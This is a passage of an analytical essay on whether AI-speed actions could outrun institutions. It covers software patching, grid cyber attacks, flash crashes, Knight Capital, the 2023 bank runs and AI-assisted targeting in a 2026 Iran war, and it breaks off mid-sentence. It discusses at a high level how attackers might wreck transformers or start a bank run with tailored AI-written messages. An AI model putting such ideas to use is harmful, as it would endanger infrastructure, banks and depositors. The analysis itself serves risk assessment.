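In an invented but plausible example, testing a patch for five days before installing it might cut the chance of a $10 million outage from 2% to 0.5%, an expected saving of $150,000. If the daily chance of a $20 million attack is 0.1%, the wait has an expected cost of $100,000, so testing is worthwhile. If AI raises that chance to 0.5%, the expected cost rises to $500,000, and the organisation should patch immediately and accept more outages. Faster attacks can therefore cause damage even when none succeeds, because defenders skip testing. If thousands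 of organisations install the same faulty patch in the same hour, their systems will all fail at about the same time.

AI can also test patches, which would reduce $t$ without raising the risk of an outage. But some of the remaining decisions are hard to hand over to AI, such as whether a repair may break other people's software or whether a hospital may switch off its records system for an hour. The person who answers for the consequences will want a say. Some equipment also can't be patched quickly. Sanabria notes that PHP runs inside twelve-year-old home routers and office storage boxes, although he considers them low-risk as long as outsiders can't reach them.

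The supply of maintainers is also a problem. Whittaker reports that the PHP Foundation receives more and more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same. If AI triples the rate at which people find flaws and the same few maintainers have to review every fix, the queue grows however fast AI writes the fixes. But any one program has a finite number of flaws, and defenders can run the same models on it before they release it. Defence might therefore do badly for some years, while people find the flaws in old software, and better afterwards. That depends on whether maintainers get the money and staff to work through the backlog, and on how quickly they add new flaws.

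### Attacks on power and industry

A decisive cyber attack would most plausibly do lasting physical damage to machinery, especially in the electricity grid. Banks, shops and ministries can restore data from a backup, but a wrecked generator has to be repaired or replaced.

Software can break machines. In a 2007 test, American government engineers wrecked a large diesel generator using only digital commands. A few years later Stuxnet, a program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, ruined about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges. The attack required very detailed knowledge of one plant, and Iran's enrichment programme later recovered and expanded.

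Attacks on real power grids have done much less. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine after spending more than six months inside the power companies' networks. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand, and restored power within about six hours, though they had to run parts of the system manually for months. A more automated grid with fewer engineers would probably have taken longer to restore.

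On this record, most attacks on power would cause blackouts that last hours or days. A longer blackout would require destroying equipment that is slow to replace, such as large transformers, at many sites at once. Suppose a region has 100 large transformers and keeps five spares. If an attack wrecks four, the spares can replace them, and the disruption might last a month. If it wrecks 30, the region must order 25 new ones, and buyers can wait two years or more for delivery. The larger attack would be carried out in seconds, but its effects would last for years. Long lead times would then make a fast attack more damaging, which neither the machine-speed position nor the industrial one usually considers.

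No attacker is known to have done this. Plants differ from one another, and many have protective devices that disconnect a machine before it destroys itself, regardless of the control software's commands. So far, each successful attack on machinery has needed months of study by specialists. AI could greatly reduce the time and expertise required. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed a British test called Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. Every other model had failed all its attempts. The result shows that a model can take over the controls in a simulation, but destroying 30 transformers would be much harder.

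Better evidence could come from testing on real equipment whether the protective devices still work when an intruder controls everything else, and from exercises in which engineers restart part of a grid after losing every control computer. Counting spare transformers and the people trained to install them would also help. If the devices work and crews can restart the grid within days, an attack using only software is unlikely to be decisive. Even then, a six-hour blackout could greatly help an army that was ready to move during it.

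## Trading algorithms and flash crashes

Financial markets were among the first places where computers competed faster than people could follow. Until the early 2000s, people handled most trades. Today the major markets are almost entirely electronic, and much of the trading is done by algorithms, which place and cancel orders by rules their owners set in advance. Several times, these algorithms have helped drive prices down within minutes, in what traders call a flash crash. The harm has mostly been easier to undo than that of a cyber attack, because an exchange can halt trading and cancel trades afterwards.

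### The crash of 6 May 2010

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed the best-known flash crash almost second by second. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) includes their joint findings.

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt that day, and share prices had been falling. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. The E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it sold all the contracts in about 20 minutes. When the company had made a similar sale partly by hand, taking price and time into account,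 the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts and began to sell them at 2:41. Over the next few minutes the price fell by about 3%. The programs then mostly traded with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Other buyers had almost disappeared. Outstanding orders to buy the E-Mini had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

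At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, some buyers came back, and the price began to rise soon after trading resumed. Five seconds is too short for officials to confer, so the pause worked only because the exchange had decided on the rule beforehand.

Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many firms' systems had shut themselves down when prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data. This left so few buyers that some shares sold for one cent, a placeholder price at which nobody had expected to trade. Most prices were back to reasonable levels by three o'clock. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. They cancelled only trades at prices more than 60% away from those just before the crash,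 so investors who had sold at half price could not have their sales reversed.

The 9% rule was dangerous because it treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. Suppose other traders would trade $V$ contracts a minute anyway, and each contract the algorithm sells changes hands $m$ times in total as fast traders pass it along. The algorithm's steady rate of sale, $S$, then satisfies

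$$S = 0.09\,(V + mS), \quad\text{so}\quad S = \frac{0.09\,V}{1 - 0.09\,m}.$$

If each contract changes hands once, the algorithm sells about 10% of $V$ a minute. This rises to about 20% if each contract changes hands six times, and to 90% if each changes hands ten times. Above 11 times, sales have no steady rate and keep growing until something else stops them. These values of $m$ are invented, but they show how trading that brings in no new buyers could have sped up the sale.

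### The dispute over the cause

CME objected to the emphasis on the fund, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the E-Minis traded that day and less than 9% of the volume during the sale. According to the regulators' timeline, the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts before the five-second pause and the rest afterwards, while prices were rising, so the sale alone can't have been enough to cause a crash. It could still have set one off in a market short of buyers.

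High-frequency traders were also suspected of causing the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2011) examined records of which account made each E-Mini trade and found that these traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. If so, the programs could take part in a crash without malfunctioning, by trading as usual in a market that could no longer absorb their trades.

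Menkveld and Yueshen, in a later paper also called *The Flash Crash*, blame a breakdown in arbitrage, the practice of buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. Arbitrage normally links trading venues, so a large seller in one venue indirectly reaches buyers in all the others. Without it, the seller reaches only the buyers in that venue. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, they report that prices across venues diverged just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. They call their evidence suggestive. *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (2012) also found that having trade split among many venues helped to explain the extreme price moves.

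In 2015 the US government also blamed the 2010 flash crash on Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel before anyone could accept them. Such orders can mislead other traders about supply. But Sarao had done the same on many other days without causing a crash, so his orders were at most a contributing factor.

Some of these accounts are compatible. The fund's sale and the fast traders' reselling explain the fall in futures fairly well, and the breakdown of arbitrage helps to explain why the fall was so uneven across shares. Crashes after hurried sales also predate fast computers. Kyle and Obizhaeva list the 2010 crash alongside older ones, including a 20% drop in stock index futures at the open three days after the crash of October 1987, when regulators also found large sell orders.

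### Racing to trade on the same news

Crashes are rare, but trading firms race one another all day. If the price of S&P 500 futures jumps in Chicago, every closely related asset is briefly mispriced elsewhere. Firms with outstanding offers at the old price rush to cancel them, and other firms rush to accept them first. They all have the same information, but an exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so one firm wins even if they all react at the same moment. Economists call this latency arbitrage, and firms have paid for microwave links, undersea cables and space next to the exchange's computers to react faster.

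The races are hard to study because ordinary market data leave out the losers, whose messages arrive too late to change anything. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, avoided this problem by obtaining all the messages, including failed attempts, that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about its 350 largest companies over nine weeks in 2015.

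| For shares in the 100 largest companies | Finding |
|---|---|
| Races per share | 537 a day, about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of trading volume | about 22% |
| Average prize | about £2 |
| Races won by the top six firms | 82% |

A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, at least 20,000 times as long as the usual winning margin in a race between trading algorithms. In about 4% of races, small random delays in the exchange's own computers let a message that arrived slightly later win.

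The races cost investors money because a firm that expects to lose some of them charges more for its standing offers. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost at about 0.0042% of trading volume, or 42 pence on a £10,000 trade. That comes to £60 million a year in Britain, according to The TRADE's *FCA study estimates HFT 'sniping' costs investors globally $5 billion a year*. The $5 billion in the headline covers share markets worldwide and is much less certain. In response to an earlier version of the study, FIA EPTA (2020), which represents trading firms, objected that London accounts for only about 2.6% of the value of shares traded on electronic order books worldwide, and that races are rarer or impossible on venues with other rules. The objection is a good reason to distrust the worldwide figure, but it does not affect the London measurements.

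The argument that rivals will remove human approval to avoid being slower clearly holds in this market, because no firm that asked a person to confirm each order could win a race. The resulting cost has been small and steady, and regulators have had years to consider it. Although these races happen too fast for people to follow, about once a minute for each large company's shares, institutions have been able to keep up.

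Exchanges could also end most of the races by changing their rules. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a fraction of a second and executes them together at a single price, so a trader gains nothing by arriving a few microseconds earlier. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%, measured by what firms charge for standing offers.

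### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, was slow to stop a malfunctioning program even though the program was its own. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to an update of the system that sent customers' orders to exchanges. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, which still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The update reused the old function's switch, so it turned that function on again on the eighth server. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, so the old function could no longer detect when an order was complete.

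When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. Over the next 45 minutes, Knight's system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. By the end, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and sold another $3.15 billion that it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of trading.

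Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before trading began, but nobody acted on them, according to the SEC's (2013) press release announcing a $12 million penalty. Senior staff saw the unwanted positions building up as soon as the market opened, then tried to diagnose the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers developed the same fault.

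In terms of the test for outrunning an institution, Knight noticed the problem quickly but took most of the 45 minutes to decide what to do. If someone had disconnected the system after five minutes, the loss might have been nearer $50 million, assuming it built up evenly. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The account collecting the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped trading when the account exceeded it. An automatic stop would have helped far more than engineers who worked faster.

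The rest of the market fared reasonably well. After the 2010 crash, American exchanges introduced circuit breakers that halted trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. *Chairman Schapiro Statement on Knight Capital Group Trading Issue* credits such halts, and clearer rules on which trades to cancel, with limiting the impact. But the cancellation rules did little for Knight. The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 shares and cancelled trades in only six of them, according to City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. Knight had to bear the rest of the loss. A group of investors saved it from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a rival, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*.

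### Why AI could make it pay to sell first

The algorithms of 2010 and 2012 followed narrow instructions. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) models what happens when more capable AI systems manage money across many markets. Each investor chooses whether to run, by selling assets or withdrawing funds, or to stay. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run exceeds $\theta$, the resilience of the financial system. An investor who runs earns nothing, while one who stays pays $c$ and receives $b$ if there is no crisis.

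An investor who has no idea what the others will do might regard every share of runners, from none to all, as equally likely. The chance that too few run to cause a crisis is then $\theta$, so staying is worth $\theta b - c$ on average. If $\theta$ is below $c/b$, this is negative and the investor runs. Others reason the same way, so a system whose resilience $\theta$ is below $c/b$ collapses.

Speed comes in because slow investors do not always get out. Suppose people who try to run succeed with probability $p$, AI systems always succeed, and AI systems make up a share $\mu$ of investors. The resilience below which the system collapses becomes

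$$\theta^{*} = \frac{c}{b}\,\big[(1-\mu)\,p + \mu\big].$$

If $c/b = 0.5$ and $p = 0.6$, a system with only human investors collapses when its resilience is below 0.30. The threshold rises to 0.40 if half of the investors are AI systems, and to 0.50 if all are. A system with a resilience of 0.35 would therefore survive with only human investors but collapse with half AI investors, even if the underlying assets were the same. Human investors' slowness protects the system because people who don't expect to get out in time have less reason to try.

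The first to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt, so selling early is safer for each institution than waiting. Danielsson and Uthemann add that AI systems trained on similar data may reach the same conclusion at the same moment. When investors disagree, some buy what others are selling, which cushions the fall. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to make markets calmer on ordinary days but crises more severe, and write that crises which once took days or weeks could unfold in "minutes or hours".

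That last forecast rests on the reasonable assumption that institutions would act as fast as their software allows. It does not follow from the equations, which give the conditions for a run but contain no measure of time. Some parts of a crisis would still be slow. A fund can sell shares in a second, but finding a buyer for an office building or a failing bank takes longer, however good the software is.

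Danielsson and Uthemann accept that halts have contained the volatility caused by high-frequency trading, but they doubt that halts would work as well against AI systems that anticipate them and move to other markets. Human investors can anticipate halts too. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January investors who feared being locked in rushed to sell, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the rule that night, when it had been in force for four days.

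Danielsson and Uthemann's main alternative is for central banks to commit in advance to lend or buy automatically once prices fall by a set amount. If AI systems take this commitment into account, a strategy that makes money only if prices fall further becomes worthless. This would remove the wait for officials to decide, but banks that are sure of a rescue can take bigger risks. A central bank that usually makes a failing institution ask for help would also be paying out before anyone knew what had gone wrong.

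### Trading agents and market-wide halts

There is little evidence so far about how AI agents behave in a real crash. In a speech on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. But in *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) warned that this could change quickly, and that agents responding the same way to the same trigger could make a stressed market more volatile.

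Breeden thinks it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee everything such agents do. She asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is also working with the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, on simulations of what makes agents herd together. Breeden presented these as questions to explore. Existing circuit breakers respond to prices, which everyone can see. To use a kill switch for faulty AI, a person or program would have to judge within seconds whether faulty models or bad news had caused a fall in prices, which would be hard.

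### Where halts and cancellations don't help

The record of flash crashes is reassuring on the whole. In 2010, prices mostly recovered within half an hour. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. American shares fell sharply but recovered within minutes, without a market-wide halt, once people learned that the report was false. Prices recovered because nothing had happened to make companies worth less.

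A halt cannot reverse a fall that has a real cause, but it can give people useful time to respond. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, circuit breakers stopped trading in all American shares on four days, yet the market kept falling until the 23rd. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American stock exchanges stayed shut for four trading days and then reopened in good order. Few other contests between machines can be paused for most of a week. However, if an attacker's aim were to close the market, a halt would achieve it.

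In some markets, no single authority can halt all trading. Currencies, for example, trade through many banks and platforms in different countries. On 7 October 2016 the pound fell about 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading. It soon regained much of that without a common halt, so one is not always necessary. CME did pause trading in sterling futures, but this partial halt may have made matters worse, because some firms used the futures as a guide to the pound's price. Cryptocurrencies also trade around the clock on exchanges with different rules. In October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, exchanges automatically closed out about $19 billion of bets made with borrowed money within a day.

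Borrowing is the most common reason a brief crash causes permanent losses. If a fund holds $100 million of shares and borrowed $90 million to buy them, a 10% fall wipes out the fund's own money. If the lender's software then sells the shares, the fund is ruined even if the price recovers an hour later, and whoever bought the shares gets the gain. An exchange could cancel the sale, but it would normally have no grounds to, because a 10% fall is far below the 60% threshold that exchanges used to cancel trades in 2010.

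Something similar happened to currency brokers on 15 January 2015, when Switzerland's central bank unexpectedly stopped holding down the franc and the currency soared within minutes. Many customers of the British broker Alpari lost more than they had deposited. Alpari had to cover the difference and was insolvent by the next day. The trades stood because there was no error to correct. People had made the central bank's decision, and it had a lasting effect on the franc's value. Circuit breakers also don't stop a bank run, because depositors can withdraw their money while the stock market is shut.

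## Bank runs by phone and wire transfer

A flash crash is often over within the hour, but a run can destroy a bank. A bank lends or invests most of its deposits and can't get that money back in a day. If too many customers withdraw at once, it has to sell investments at a loss or borrow cash. If it can do neither, regulators close it.

Joining a run can be perfectly rational. An open bank pays withdrawals in full, in the order they arrive, so the losses fall on whoever is left. Suppose a bank's assets are worth a share $V$ of its deposits, and customers withdraw a share $w$ before it closes. If nobody has deposit insurance, each dollar still in the bank is then worth

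$$\frac{V - w}{1 - w}.$$

If a bank has $V = 0.9$, the customers who stay get 90 cents on the dollar if nobody withdraws, 80 cents if half the money leaves and 23 cents if 87% does. The total loss is the same each time, but fewer customers share it. Selling assets in a hurry also lowers $V$, so a run can ruin a bank that was sound before the run began. A customer loses almost nothing by leaving early.

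Deposit insurance removes the incentive to run. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers deposits up to $250,000, which protects most households but only a small part of a large company's cash.

### Silicon Valley Bank's last two days

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that backed them. By early 2023 its customers were spending their deposits faster than it had forecast, and rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds. *Rushing to Judgment and the Banking Crisis of 2023* (Kelly and Rose, 2025) gives the times of the events that followed.

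At 4:06 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesday 8 March, SVB announced that it was selling bonds at a $1.8 billion loss and needed to raise capital. By coincidence, Silvergate, a bank for cryptocurrency firms, announced 24 minutes later that it was closing. On Thursday SVB's customers asked for $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. The bank expected to pay out more than $100 billion on Friday, but regulators closed it at 11:39 a.m. Eastern time, shortly before it would have opened on the West Coast and less than 44 hours after SVB's announcement.

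Customers of Signature, a New York bank that also served crypto firms, withdrew 20% of its deposits that Friday, and regulators closed it on Sunday. First Republic, in San Francisco, lost 14% on Friday and 23% on Monday. Eleven large banks then deposited $30 billion in it, and it survived until 1 May.

In the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023), the economic historian Jonathan Rose compared these runs with earlier ones.

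| Bank | Start of run | Share of deposits withdrawn | Time | Insured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 30% | 10 days | 15% |
| Washington Mutual | September 2008 | 10% | 16 days | 74% |
| SVB | March 2023 | 25%, and 62% more due the next day | 1 day | 6% |
| Signature | March 2023 | 20%, and 9% more due the next day | 1 day | 10% |
| First Republic | March 2023 | 57% | 7 to 14 days | 32% |

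Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in 16 days, less than half of what SVB lost on the Thursday alone. A lack of deposit insurance can't fully explain the difference in speed, because Continental's depositors were barely better insured than Signature's.

### How much of the speed came from technology

The usual explanation is that customers now read bad news on their phones and move their money with an app. In its review of SVB's failure, the Federal Reserve described coordinated withdrawals "fueled by social media".

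Rose thinks this explains only a small part of the speed. Large companies could already send money electronically in 1984, and Continental sold software that let them order transfers from their computer terminals. An FDIC official who lived through the run on Continental called it "lightning fast". Rose estimates that later technology sped up withdrawals by several hours, or by a day or two at most.

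Rough arithmetic supports him. SVB would have lost 87% of its deposits in two days if it had stayed open. If slower technology had stretched that to four days, it would have lost about 22% a day, compared with about 4% per working day at Continental. On these figures, faster technology doubled the speed of SVB's run, but the run would have been about five times as fast as Continental's even without it.

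Rose attributes most of that difference to the customers. SVB's depositors shared the same venture capital backers, some of whom advised them to withdraw. Signature's and Silvergate's crypto clients traded with one another and were used to moving money instantly. Continental's corporate customers came from all over the economy and had less reason to act together.

Kelly and Rose also point out that banking apps typically limit withdrawals to four or five figures a day, whereas the run on Signature consisted of just 1,600 withdrawals averaging $11.6 million. They also look at five crypto firms that suffered runs in 2022. Their customers had no insurance, withdrew mainly through apps and discussed the firms constantly on Twitter, yet the runs lasted ten days on average and took out only about 21% of the funds. The firms eventually froze withdrawals, which complicates the comparison, but even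 before the freezes, money left more slowly than it had left Continental.

*Dissecting Depositor Flight*, by Karyen Chu and colleagues in the FDIC's *Staff Studies* (2026), provides more independent evidence from the deposit and wire-transfer records of SVB, Signature and First Republic. At SVB, the largest 0.5% of depositors each had at least $49 million, and 74% of them ran, according to Banking Dive. Wire transfers made up 87% of SVB's $89.9 billion net loss of deposits, according to PCBB's *What the FDIC’s New Deposit Run Study Reveals for CFIs* (2026). Many businesses emptied even the accounts they used for day-to-day operations. Fully insured retail customers mostly stayed, and at SVB their balances grew, according to American Banker's *FDIC: Big depositors drove run risk in 2023*.

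Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, reached a similar result from payments between banks. They identified 22 banks whose net outflows were more than five standard deviations above normal. On the days of the runs, these banks sent roughly three times as much money as usual but made only about 20% more payments. The system that handles most small transfers showed almost no sign of a run.

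These findings make it very unlikely that ordinary people with banking apps caused the runs. They are weaker evidence that technology mattered little, because a record of a wire transfer does not show how its sender heard the news or how long the sender would have taken in 1984. According to press reports that Kelly and Rose quote, warnings about SVB spread on WhatsApp and by email well before they appeared on Twitter. A close-knit group of depositors can act within hours partly because its members all carry phones. Rose's two causes, connected customers and better technology, are therefore hard to separate.

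### What slowed the runs

American banks send most large payments through Fedwire, a Federal Reserve network that doesn't run on weekends. Banks also stop processing transfers at the end of the day. Customers were waiting to withdraw more than $100 billion from SVB when it closed, so the overnight pause kept most of its deposits in the bank.

Officials then had the weekend to decide what to do. On Sunday 12 March, about two and a half days after SVB closed, they guaranteed every deposit at SVB and Signature, however large. The law required recommendations from the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, and a decision by the Treasury Secretary in consultation with the president. The FDIC estimates that it absorbed $16.7 billion of losses that uninsured depositors would otherwise have borne, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). The Government Accountability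 Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) that the intervention had probably helped prevent further instability.

The guarantee did not end the runs immediately. Cipriani and colleagues found that 19 banks had runs on Monday, the day after the announcement, perhaps because it formally covered only the two failed banks. Customers also kept withdrawing money from SVB, which had reopened under FDIC control. SVB's net loss was $89.9 billion, of which $42 billion left on the first Thursday, so roughly half must have left after the guarantee. But *Anatomy of the Bank Runs in March 2023* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024) shows that the unusual outflows at other banks had stopped by Tuesday. The surviving banks got through by borrowing, and three quarters of those with detailed records ended the week with more cash than before.

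Limited hours also slowed the rescue. A bank must pledge collateral to get an emergency loan from the Federal Reserve, and for some assets the deadline for a same-day loan is 9:15 a.m. Pacific time. Sablik (2024), in *Central Bank Lending Lessons from the 2023 Bank Crisis*, reports that Signature had already pledged assets to another lender and resolved the competing claims with "minutes to spare" before the Federal Reserve's wire room closed. SVB had not tested its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve in 2022.

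A bank has to borrow quickly because it keeps so little cash. The banks that suffered runs in March 2023 had held cash worth only 3.7% of their assets on average. Cash equal to 4% of a bank's deposits would last almost a full working day at Continental's pace of withdrawals, but only about an hour and a half of a ten-hour day at SVB's Thursday pace.

### Sunday payments and AI treasurers

The Federal Reserve (2025) plans to run Fedwire 22 hours a day from Sunday through Friday, starting in 2028 or 2029, which would shorten the weekly pause from about two days to about one. If those hours had applied in 2023, and Signature had processed transfers on Sunday, its customers could have kept withdrawing while officials worked on the guarantee. Longer hours could also help a bank in trouble, but only if the Federal Reserve's lending staff and its systems for pledging collateral were available during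 those hours.

The Federal Reserve's FedNow service already sends money instantly at any hour. Since late 2025 it has capped each payment at $10 million, and banks can set lower limits, but these caps would only slightly inconvenience a customer who can split a large withdrawal into smaller ones.

Letting AI agents manage company cash would remove a different delay, the time a person takes to hear the news and decide. SVB made its announcement late on a Wednesday afternoon, and the mass withdrawals came the next day. Agents could have read the announcement and, within minutes, ordered transfers to accounts they had opened in advance. If they had withdrawn 87% of the deposits in an hour, a bank holding 4% of its deposits in cash would have run out in under three minutes. Being able to withdraw faster would also make customers more willing to run, as in Danielsson and Uthemann's model.

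Agents might also run on banks that people would have left alone. In March 2023, shares in 30 banks fell by more than 20%, but Cipriani and colleagues found runs at only nine of them. Agents told to withdraw deposits from any bank whose shares fell that far would have run on all 30. Breeden's warning about agents that respond alike to the same trigger would then apply to deposits as well as trading.

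But an agent could also remove a company's reason to run by spreading its deposits across enough banks to insure them all. A company with $10 million can do this by keeping $250,000 at each of 40 banks. This is tedious for a person but would be easy for software, and some services already do it for a fee. It is hardly practical for a company with $1 billion, which would need 4,000 banks. The largest depositors ran most in 2023, so agents would probably make runs rarer at banks with many medium-sized customers and faster at banks that depend on a few very large ones.

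### Starting a run on purpose

An attacker could start a bank run without frightening the public. Signature's 60 largest depositors held about 40% of its deposits, so a convincing private message to a few dozen finance directors might have been enough. AI could write each of them a different message in the style of an investor or colleague they trusted. If AI agents managed the cash, false news might prompt them to withdraw it directly, much as a false report of explosions at the White House moved share prices in 2013.

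Something like this may have happened in Bulgaria. In June 2014, anonymous messages warned that First Investment Bank, one of the country's largest, was about to fail. Customers withdrew about 800 million leva (about $550 million) within hours. Police arrested several people on suspicion of spreading the rumours. It is unclear how much the messages mattered, because the central bank had taken control of another large lender a week earlier and people were already nervous. The government arranged emergency credit for the banks within days, and First Investment Bank survived.

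The target bank's financial condition matters a great deal. *Bank Runs and Failures*, a set of lecture notes, describes work by Correia, Luck and Verner on how banks' finances deteriorated before 5,120 American bank failures between 1863 and 2024. The banks that failed in March 2023 had also suffered large losses. An attacker would therefore do best to pick a weak bank, but even then could not count on a run. Cipriani and colleagues found many banks that were weaker on paper than the 22 that had runs, yet did not have one.

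A rival could thus plausibly make a vulnerable bank fail, and with enough attempts would probably succeed somewhere. Bringing down a country's whole banking system would be much harder, because the government can guarantee deposits and the central bank can lend unlimited amounts of its own currency. The attacker would have to spread the runs faster than officials could agree on a rescue. In 2023 officials needed a weekend to do so, but they might have only a few hours if payments ran on Sundays and AI systems managed companies' cash.

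Officials could avoid that race by arranging the loans in advance. A working group of the Group of Thirty, a body of senior economists and bankers, has recommended that banks pledge enough collateral to the Federal Reserve to cover all the deposits and other funding that could be withdrawn suddenly. A bank could then borrow as fast as its customers withdrew, and they would have much less reason to hurry. But banks would have to hold more of the assets that the Federal Reserve accepts as collateral, and might lend less to other borrowers.

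## Fast targeting and slow resupply in the 2026 Iran war

An army that runs out of missiles may have to wait years for more, whereas a bank that runs out of cash can borrow within hours. The three positions disagree about how far a physical move can get on existing stocks. The US–Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, offers some evidence. American forces used AI to process targets quickly, and they fired some missiles far faster than factories could replace them. But people directed this war, with help from AI, against a much weaker opponent, so it is only indirect evidence about a rivalry between AI systems.

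### What Maven does

American commanders managed their targets with the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Analysts used to collect drone video, radar data and intelligence reports from separate systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven puts all of this on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

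Image-recognition programs search the video and satellite pictures and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. A person reviews the label. Maven then ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit the target, taking account of distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. A language model, in this war Anthropic's Claude, lets analysts ask questions in ordinary English and can suggest courses of action.

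Much of the gain comes from easier data collection. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Maven project, said analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. By Amdahl's law, instant collection would speed up their work about 33-fold. Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection, but they help explain how a small team could do the work of a large one.

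The best-known claim about Maven is that 20 people used it in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) repeats the figure, which comes from a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The corps matched the performance of the 2003 targeting cell in exercises, where no real enemy was hiding or jamming the corps's sensors. Cameras and communications had also improved since 2003, so the reduction in staff wasn't due to Maven alone.

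The comparison also measures staff rather than time. Needing a hundredth of the people for the same work lets an army handle many more targets at once, but it doesn't make any single strike a hundred times faster.

### From 1,000 targets a day to 400

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Israel struck over 750 more, Park reports in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, a CSIS analysis. CSIS describes the American total as ten times what was possible before Maven. But US forces were working from a list that Central Command had drawn up long before the war, so the first day's total is poor evidence of how fast Maven could find new targets. Maven may have helped them match weapons to targets and track the results.

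The pace soon eased, picked up again between days 7 and 10, and then settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Park explains that aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. The original target list was also running out, and staff needed time to identify each new target, confirm the identification and plan an attack. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets over 38 days, or about 340 a day.

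Software can schedule repairs and rest better, but it can't remove the need for them. It can also speed up the search for targets, but only while there are targets worth finding. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites an Axios report that by July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their target list. An army that finds targets faster runs out of them sooner, unless it adds less important ones.

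Air planning adds a further delay. In the standard cycle that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe, planners need 72 hours to coordinate aircraft and crews for a day's attacks. If software cut the time to identify a target from six hours to zero, the total would fall from 78 hours to 72, about 8%. The full cycle doesn't apply to every strike, because commanders can divert aircraft that are already flying. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could greatly shorten the cycle itself. They see the main obstacle as access to data, much of which individual units keep in slides and spreadsheets.

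The gains were largest where the task was only to pass on information. The Washington Institute reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. That could save the lives of a crew flying towards a missile launcher.

### Five years of Tomahawks in 39 days

The first phase of the war lasted 39 days, until a ceasefire in April. The Tomahawks that US forces fired in that time represent more than

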